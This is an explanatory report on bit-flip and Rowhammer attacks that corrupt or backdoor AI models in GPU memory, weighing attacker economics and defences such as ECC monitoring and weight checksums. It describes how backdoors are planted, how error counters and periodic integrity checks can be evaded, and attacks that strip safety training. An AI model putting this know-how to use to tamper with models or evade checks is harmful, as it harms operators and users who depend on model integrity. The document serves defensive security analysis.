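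Wiz sells security products and benefits when flaws look serious, but an advisory from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, also confirms the danger. It lists data tampering among the possible results, along with disclosure of information and loss of service.

GPUBreach also gives an attacker root on the host, but only if the card has weak memory cells in usable places. The container flaw didn't depend on the memory, so it could have worked even on servers with HBM, where no one has published a successful Rowhammer attack.

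Software flaws don't last as long, however. Wiz reported this one to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Installing the corrected version protects a server from the flaw, whereas a weak memory cell stays weak until someone replaces or retires it. An attacker who relies on software flaws has to find servers that nobody has updated, or wait for another flaw.

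An attacker may not have to wait long for another such flaw, since Wiz had disclosed a similar one in the same toolkit a year earlier. Wiz had also used comparable container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. It therefore recommends separating customers with virtual machines as well as containers. That would stop a container escape from reaching other customers, but might not stop Rowhammer, which can work across virtual machines that share memory chips.

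### The case for attacking memory

The memory attack's main advantage is that the model's file never changes. An operator who compares the file with the original will find nothing wrong, nor will an investigator who examines the disk after an accident. The altered copy disappears when the server reloads the weights. According to SecurityWeek, investigators would probably never discover the cause of an accident caused this way, and Roy and colleagues write that such attacks leave no forensic traces.

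That claim is correct for the file, but it goes too far when applied to the machine. When ECC is on, an NVIDIA workstation card corrects a single bit flip and adds one to a counter that ordinary users can read. According to Lin and colleagues, an uncorrectable error also makes the card permanently replace the damaged row with a spare at its next reset. After nine such errors in one memory bank, or 512 across the card, the card reports itself as defective and eligible for return. GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, so an attacker who kept hammering one bank could reach the nine-error limit in about nine hours.

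Memory also fails by chance, which gives the attacker some cover. NVIDIA wouldn't build in spare rows and error counters if it didn't expect ordinary faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the cards' HBM interrupted the work 72 times in 54 days. That is one interruption for every

16,000 × 54 / 72 = 12,000 days

of running a single card, or about 33 years. In a large data centre, someone therefore deals with a memory fault every day or so, and the normal response is to restart the job or replace the card. Neither requires anyone to ask whether the fault was deliberate.

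A single wrong bit could easily pass as one of these faults, but sustained hammering produces far more errors. With ECC off, GPUThor caused about 600 flips an hour on the A6000. With ECC on, most of them would have appeared as corrected errors. Even allowing for the different types of memory, no healthy card produces that many by chance. Roy and colleagues' claim therefore fits best where ECC is off, because the card then can't detect the flips. Lin and colleagues report that Amazon and Google let customers turn off ECC on the GPUs they rent. Turning it off makes the attack easier and removes the best record of it.

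The provider may have other evidence, such as records of which account rented the neighbouring space on the server and of that account's hours of unusual memory traffic. But someone has to suspect an attack before looking for these records, and the provider may have deleted them by then.

### The case against

The attack disappears when the model is reloaded, which is also its greatest weakness. A restart, a software update or a move to another server removes the altered weights, and the attacker may not know when that will happen. If an operator restarts the service every night, a backdoor lasts a day at most. The same memory cells stay weak, so the attacker can try again if the model returns to that machine. But they have to get the right part of the model back onto the right cell.

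Flipping bits during training, as in WBP, makes the change last. But the attack then loses its main advantage, because the altered weights are saved in a file that anyone can inspect.

Hammering can also wreck the attacker's own work. On a workstation card with ECC, an uncorrectable error stops every program. The server then has to reload the weights, which erases any flips the attacker has already made. On a card without ECC, extra flips don't stop the card, but they may damage other parts of the model or another program.

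These extra flips make published success rates a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. Roy and colleagues say that earlier results typically come from one favourable outcome on one device. Their method takes the extra flips into account. On three DDR4 chips, it sent close to 90 per cent of triggered images to the chosen class and kept accuracy on ordinary images above 83 per cent. That is more convincing than a near-perfect result in a simulation, but a backdoor that fails about one time in ten may not be reliable enough for an attacker with only one chance to use it.

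### Would it pay?

SecurityWeek doubts that criminals who want money will use OneFlip, because they prefer easy targets with a high return on their effort. The argument is persuasive for ordinary theft, since a criminal can sell stolen data or demand payment to unlock encrypted files, but an altered model has no obvious buyer.

Changing a few weights would usually be the least lucrative use of these skills. A criminal could instead use bit flips to take over the whole machine, as BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes, and then steal customers' data, cryptographic keys or the model itself.

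Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward. The German news site heise contrasts this with the $43,000 that Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, and concludes that Google doesn't consider the danger particularly high. The reward is weak evidence of that, because the memory and the driver are part of NVIDIA's product, and a company has less reason to pay well for flaws in something it doesn't make. The reward does suggest that a researcher who wants to earn money by reporting flaws would do better to study browsers.

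An attacker with nothing to sell could still try extortion, but encrypting files or stealing data would give them more leverage than corrupting a model's weights. A company that depends on its model might pay to keep it working, and Li and colleagues list damage to a provider's reputation among the possible harms of their attack. But the threat is much weaker if the victim can restore the model by reloading a file. The extortionist would have to keep attacking, for example by using GPUThor to crash a card repeatedly, and the victim could respond by moving to a server without other tenants. Restarting a server doesn't recover encrypted files, and nobody can undo the theft of data.

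A threat to reveal a backdoor has the same problem. The attacker has to demonstrate the trigger to prove that the backdoor exists, and the victim can then reload the original weights. A company that sells security systems might still pay something to avoid the embarrassment, but the attacker would have given away the part that was hardest to make.

Sabotage for hire suits this attack better. The client pays for an effect on someone else, so the attacker doesn't need to sell anything to the victim or reveal that an attack took place. SecurityWeek gives the example of a backdoored face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain type of glasses as the company's chief executive. A client who needed to get past the system only once wouldn't mind if the backdoor disappeared afterward, and might prefer it.

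The fee would have to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones:

break-even fee = cost of an attempt / chance of success

Suppose an attempt takes two specialists three months and each expects $10,000 a month, for a total of $60,000. If the attack has an even chance of working, they need a fee of at least $120,000 to break even. At a chance of one in 32, the figure used earlier for five uncertain steps, they need $1.92 million. Later jobs could be cheaper if the victims had the same hardware. If one took two weeks, it would cost about $10,000, and the fee needed at one in 32 would be $320,000.

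Some clients could afford these sums, but they could also pay someone to bribe a guard or steal an administrator's password. The memory attack is worth its price only if those methods are unavailable or the client badly wants to hide the cause. SecurityWeek's argument therefore holds for most criminals, except possibly a few well-paid saboteurs.

This reasoning doesn't hold for state services, which SecurityWeek expects to judge an attack by its political effect. An intelligence service that wants a rival's system to fail once, without starting a diplomatic crisis, has good reason to value a fault that looks accidental. SecurityWeek says that elite state attackers could already be using the method but offers no evidence that any are. State services would also compare the method with their other options, some of which criminals lack.

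### Has anyone done it?

No confirmed case of this attack is public. In August 2025 Johnivan wrote that OneFlip had yet to appear outside research. In 2026 Sims reported the same of Rowhammer attacks in general, including those on passwords, keys and operating systems. In their GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues reviewed earlier Rowhammer attacks and cited only demonstrations by researchers.

This record is long for Rowhammer as a whole. Heise dates the first such attacks to 2015, so criminals and states have had more than ten years to use them. It is much shorter for attacks on models in GPU memory, since the GPUHammer team planned to release the first code for one only after 12 August 2025.

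A lack of known exploitation soon after a flaw becomes public is weak evidence about whether attackers will use it, even when the flaw is easy to exploit. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the container flaw on 18 July 2025, three days after NVIDIA's bulletin. Its assessment, included in MITRE's public register of security flaws (MITRE, 2025), lists no known exploitation but rates the potential technical impact as "total".

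How much the absence of cases shows also depends on how many attacks would come to light. If each has a chance d of being detected and made public, the chance that n attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)^n

If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of being detected, ten attacks would all stay hidden about 90 per cent of the time, but 300 would all stay hidden only 5 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent is a guess, since nobody knows the real rate. Even so, the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against widespread use, but almost no evidence against a handful of careful operations.

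The rate must also depend on the attacker's aim. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack, so a wave of extortion would probably have become public by now, even if some victims paid quietly. A backdoor is designed to avoid the attention that a wrecked model attracts. Operators could find a backdoor by comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy, but according to Li and colleagues, operators typically do this only from time to time because frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth.

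## Which defences remove which condition?

An operator can stop most outside attackers by running the model on a server with no other tenants and no untrusted programs. On a shared server, checking all the weights once a minute would limit a backdoor to about a minute and would probably use less than 1 per cent of the machine's capacity. Keeping the weights private prevents most precise changes but not sabotage. Few defences work once an attacker has root or physical access.

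| Defence | Condition it affects | Whom it stops | Against root on the host | Against hands-on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server without other tenants | Code on the same machine | Anyone who has to rent a place there | No help | No help |
| Private weights | Knowledge of the model | Anyone who wants a precise change and can't steal the weights | Little help, since root can usually read them | Little help, unless the memory is encrypted |
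| Private fine-tuning | Knowledge of the exact weights | Most attackers who have only the public model | Little help | Little help |
| ECC and refresh defences | Memory that flips | Attackers with weaker hammering methods | No help, since root can write normally | Little help |
| Monitoring of memory errors | Right data on a weak cell, which takes time to arrange | Attackers who need hours of hammering | No help | No help |
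| Input filtering | A way to present a trigger | Some users of backdoors | No help | Some help |
| Software checks on weights | None, but a change doesn't last | Attackers who need a lasting change | No help if root can alter the checking program | Some help |
| Checks built into the processor | None, but the processor rejects changed weights | Anyone who alters the memory | Should work | Might work, but untested |

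### Keeping other programs off the machine

A dedicated host keeps other customers out of both GPU memory and host memory. Renting a whole GPU in a shared server keeps them out of GPU memory only.

A dedicated server is expensive for a small program but costs almost nothing extra for a language model that needs the whole server. Models that need only part of a GPU fall in between. If four customers share a GPU that rents for $1 an hour, each pays about 25 cents an hour. With its own GPU, each would pay the full $1, or about $550 more a month.

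TNW reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a GPU between tenants who don't trust one another. It notes that this advice conflicts with the business of newer cloud companies that sell shared GPU time by the hour. Short-term capacity already costs twice as much as long-term capacity, and giving every tenant a separate card would make it even more expensive.

A dedicated host stops a lone criminal or a small expert team whose only way onto the server is to rent space on it, but not an employee with an account or untrusted code that the operator runs. Operators therefore need to run untrusted code on a different machine from the model they want to protect.

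### Keeping the weights private

Keeping the weights secret protects against backdoors much better than against sabotage, because FrameFlip and blind flipping don't require the attacker to know the weights. An operator who runs an open-weight model unchanged can't use this defence, because the weights are already public.

Such an operator can fine-tune the model and keep the result private, so the attacker doesn't know which planned flips still work. Fine-tuning may reduce accuracy somewhat. In the OneFlip paper's retraining test, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on ImageNet, stayed the same on GTSRB and rose slightly on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning on a shared machine also exposes the model to the WBP attack, so the training needs the same protection as the finished model.

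### Blocking the trigger

A backdoor is useless if the attacker can't get the trigger to the model. The OneFlip paper says that filtering suspicious inputs may hinder its attack, but expects that an attacker could switch to triggers that are harder to notice. An operator can also restrict who may send inputs, which is easy for a company's internal service but almost impossible for a camera on a public road.

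### Watching for memory errors

An attacker has to find a weak cell before using it, and on memory with ECC the search leaves a record. Lin and colleagues say that a sudden rise in corrected errors, or in the number of damaged rows that the card replaces, can reveal an attack. The counters already exist, so monitoring them requires little beyond staff time to respond to alarms.

An alarm triggered by corrected errors gives an earlier warning than one triggered by uncorrectable errors. During GPUThor's four days of preparation with ECC on, the researchers used a method that avoids uncorrectable errors, so an operator who waited for one would have had no warning. By the time an uncorrectable error occurred, it could be too late.

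Lin and colleagues describe two gaps in this defence. The card doesn't replace a row after a triple flip that ECC wrongly "corrects", and the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. At GPUThor's rate of about 600 flips an hour on the A6000, the counter would reach 3,000 in about five hours if each flip registered once. A monitoring system that looks only for new increases could miss any later errors, so operators need to check the counter at least hourly and investigate any card on which it has stopped.

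Someone also has to recognise the errors as a possible attack. *How-To Respond to Uncorrectable ECC Errors*, Roark's guide for customers of the cloud provider Crusoe, says that such an error "signifies a physical fault in the GPU's memory". That is usually correct, and a support team that treated every fault as an attack would waste most of its time. One way to tell a fault from an attack is to move the tenant to another card. If the errors stay with the old card, it is probably faulty, but if they follow the tenant, the tenant's program is probably causing them.

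### Checksums over the weights

An integrity check tests whether the weights have changed. It doesn't remove any of the five conditions an attacker needs, but it can make meeting them pointless.

The simplest kind of check uses a checksum, a short number calculated from a larger amount of data. The operator calculates it from the clean weights, stores it somewhere safe and later repeats the calculation on the weights in memory. If the two numbers differ, the weights have changed.

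Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed an early version for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits of information about it:

S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The most damaging flip in an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128, which always reverses S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which reverses S_A instead. Two in opposite directions cancel out, and the check misses them. To make cancelling flips hard to arrange, RADAR forms each group from weights in scattered positions and uses a secret key to choose which weights to add and which to subtract.

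In tests on ResNet-18, ten bit flips cut accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 to 0.2 per cent. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which restored accuracy to about 61 per cent with groups of 512 weights. On a simulated processor, the check added 1.8 per cent to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.3 per cent to that of the smaller ResNet-20. The figure of below 1 per cent in the paper's abstract excludes the time needed to scatter each group's weights, a step that makes the check harder to evade.

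A more thorough checksum called CRC added 9.7 and 27 per cent on the same processor. RADAR adds less because it concentrates on the top bit of each weight, which earlier attacks nearly always targeted. An attacker who can succeed with smaller changes to the weights is more likely to get past it.

### Newer checks for language models

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's output instead of adding up its weights. The operator runs a fixed piece of text through the clean model and stores the numbers that the last layer produces. Later, the server runs the same text again and checks that the numbers match exactly. A changed weight in an early layer alters the inputs to all the layers after it, so even a small change tends to show up in the last layer's output.

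The researchers flipped 500,000 random single bits in each of ten language models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. With a 200-token test text, the check caught 91.1 to 99.8 per cent of the flips. The abstract's figure of more than 94 per cent is true of only five of the ten models. Running the check after every prompt added between 1.0 and 7.7 per cent to the running time. With a 1,000-token text, the check caught at least 96.8 per cent of the flips, but the added time rose to between 3.5 and 28.9 per cent.

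Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on the models' prediction error. The check also caught every attempt at two attacks that remove a model's safety training, one of them PrisonBreak. However, the tests didn't include a backdoor, and the test text wouldn't contain a backdoor's trigger. An exact comparison may still reveal the backdoor, but a checksum that covers every bit is safer because it doesn't depend on the change affecting how the model handles a particular text.

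When LM-Fix finds damage, it can repair up to 50 weights per layer using extra data that takes up 1.9 to 5 per cent as much memory as the model. The researchers report that this is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. Speed matters if an attacker keeps trying, because repeated reloads could themselves make the service unavailable.

In a third approach, the processor checks the weights as it reads them. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides check bits in the least significant bits of the weights. The chip uses a secret key to verify each block of 256 or 512 bytes as it arrives, and holds back the results until verification is complete. This added 0.41 per cent to the running time for reading the weights of a half-billion-weight language model, compared with 1.95 per cent for a conventional scheme that stores its check codes separately. Hiding the bits raised prediction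 error by less than 0.4 per cent on average in the 4-bit models tested. However, SILK needs a new chip, so operators cannot switch it on in existing GPUs. Qi and colleagues tested a circuit design in simulation.

### Can an attacker act between checks?

The OneFlip researchers object that an attacker can flip a bit between periodic checks, and that frequent checks are costly. A rough calculation shows how much memory bandwidth they would need. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. If its GPUs can together read 3 terabytes a second, one complete read takes

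140 / 3,000 ≈ 0.047 seconds

| Time between checks | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.001% |
| 1 minute | 0.08% |
| 10 seconds | 0.5% |
| 1 second | 4.7% |

These figures are a lower bound, because they include reading the weights but not calculating the checksum. If the calculation made each check take ten times as long, a check every minute would still take only 0.8 per cent of the time. Copying the weights to the CPU for checking would be slower, taking 2.8 seconds at an assumed 50 gigabytes a second, but would mostly use a connection that the model rarely uses while answering requests.

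The measured overheads are higher mainly because those checks ran far more often. RADAR's check of ResNet-18 took 0.06 seconds and the CRC check took 0.32 seconds, but both ran every time the model classified an image. If they had run once a minute, they would have used 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of the time. Overhead is therefore a weak objection to checking every minute, but a stronger one to checking every second.

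The gap between checks is a more serious problem, although how serious depends on what the attacker wants. A backdoor that would otherwise last until the next restart, perhaps weeks away, lasts at most about a minute. That ruins the attack for anyone who needs repeated use. But someone who has to fool a face-recognition system once can flip the bit and present the trigger straight away. If they need the flip to survive for d seconds and don't know when the next check is due, their chance of finishing before a check every T seconds is

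1 − d/T

Suppose an attacker corrupts the weights at a random moment and needs them to stay corrupted for ten seconds. If the operator checks the weights every minute, the attacker has an 83 per cent chance of getting those ten seconds before the next check. Checking every ten seconds reduces that chance to zero, provided the operator stops the model as soon as a check fails.

Long intervals between weight checks can leave time for an attack, because an attacker who has already found weak memory cells may need only about a minute to cause the flips, as in DeepHammer. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals can be safe because Rowhammer is slow, and cite about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one useful flip on a GPU. The attacker spends most of that time looking for weak cells, when the weights are still intact and a check finds nothing. GPUThor has also cut the search to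 about a minute on some cards without ECC.

LM-Fix can close the gap by running its check after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it. A flip normally stays in place until something rewrites the memory, so a flip that affected the answer should still be there when the check runs. The 1.0 to 7.7 per cent overhead is for this arrangement. The main drawback is that the service must hold back the whole answer, whereas chatbots usually show each word as they produce it. That hardly matters for a system that approves payments or opens doors, where a single wrong answer can do the most damage.

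### What a check on the weights misses

A useful check has to cover all the weights. Checking only the most important ones would save time, but attackers can use others. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests an idealised defence in which the operator knows which bits the attack would target and prevents up to 100 of them from being flipped. The attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every model, because it could use other bits.

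Even a perfect checksum over the weights misses attacks such as FrameFlip, which target the program that uses the weights. LM-Fix runs the model, so it can detect wrong results whatever their cause.

Neither kind of check covers a language model's KV cache well. The cache temporarily keeps intermediate results in memory for text that the model has already processed, and a server may reuse them for several users whose prompts begin the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposes calculating a hash, a kind of checksum, when the server stores a block of the cache and again at each reuse. If the two hashes differ, the server discards the block and recalculates it from the weights. SILK's design protects the KV cache as well as the weights.

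### Attackers with root or hands-on access

ECC and error monitoring don't help against an attacker with root access, who can change the weights with ordinary writes that cause no memory errors. The attacker can also switch off a checking program or make it report that nothing is wrong. RADAR explicitly assumes that the attacker can't corrupt the operating system. Storing the correct checksum on another computer doesn't solve this, because the compromised server still calculates the checksum that is compared with it.

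Checks in the processor are more promising. SILK treats everything outside the chip as untrusted, including the memory and its connections, and keeps the keys on the chip. An attacker with root who overwrote a weight in memory would lack the key needed to make the new value pass the check, and the chip would reject it. SILK doesn't protect against a malicious model that someone has authorised, so whoever controls the signing of new models can still replace the whole model. Confidential computing also limits what root on the host can do.

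An attacker with physical access can defeat more of these measures. A dedicated host does not stop a technician who can open it, and a device placed between the processor and memory can alter data without hammering the memory. SILK's checks should in principle catch such changes, since the chip receives the same altered data as it would if the memory itself had changed. But Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and no one has tested the design against such a device.

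An operator can also compare the answers of two servers in different places, with any randomness in the model switched off. Even an attacker with root on one server would have to corrupt both in the same way to avoid detection. This doubles the computation for every request, and Tahmasivand and colleagues consider duplicate hardware impractical for large deployments. Comparing only one request in a hundred would add about 1 per cent to the computation and would soon reveal a wrecked model, but it would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching a trigger that is used once.

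### What operators are advised to do

NVIDIA's main advice in July 2025 was to use ECC. Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Owners of earlier models had to check the setting for the card's main ECC themselves.

After GPUThor, NVIDIA expanded this into several layers of protection. OSG told research computing centres in August 2026 that NVIDIA recommends ECC together with an active IOMMU, data-centre products where security matters more, monitoring of memory errors and unexpected resets, and a review of how customers share GPUs. NVIDIA says the IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the card to root on the host. It does not always block that route, since GPUThor used a triple flip to get root with the IOMMU on.

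OSG told its members to start with shared systems, cards with GDDR6 memory, and machines where users can run any GPU program. Those priorities match the conditions for the attack well. But none of the measures NVIDIA lists would check whether a model's weights are still correct.

Standards bodies have concentrated on the memory chips. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, includes error correction on the chip itself (on-die ECC) in its GDDR7 specification. TNW reports that a complete fix would need stronger error correction or the refresh defences designed for DDR5, neither of which can be added to cards already in use. Lin and colleagues note that, for many of these hardware defences, nobody has worked out how much they would slow a GPU or how much extra storage they would need.

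The closest official requirement for the weights themselves is a general one in NIST's SP 800-53, which calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. An operator could reasonably apply this to weights in memory, but SP 800-53 lets each organisation decide what to check and how often.
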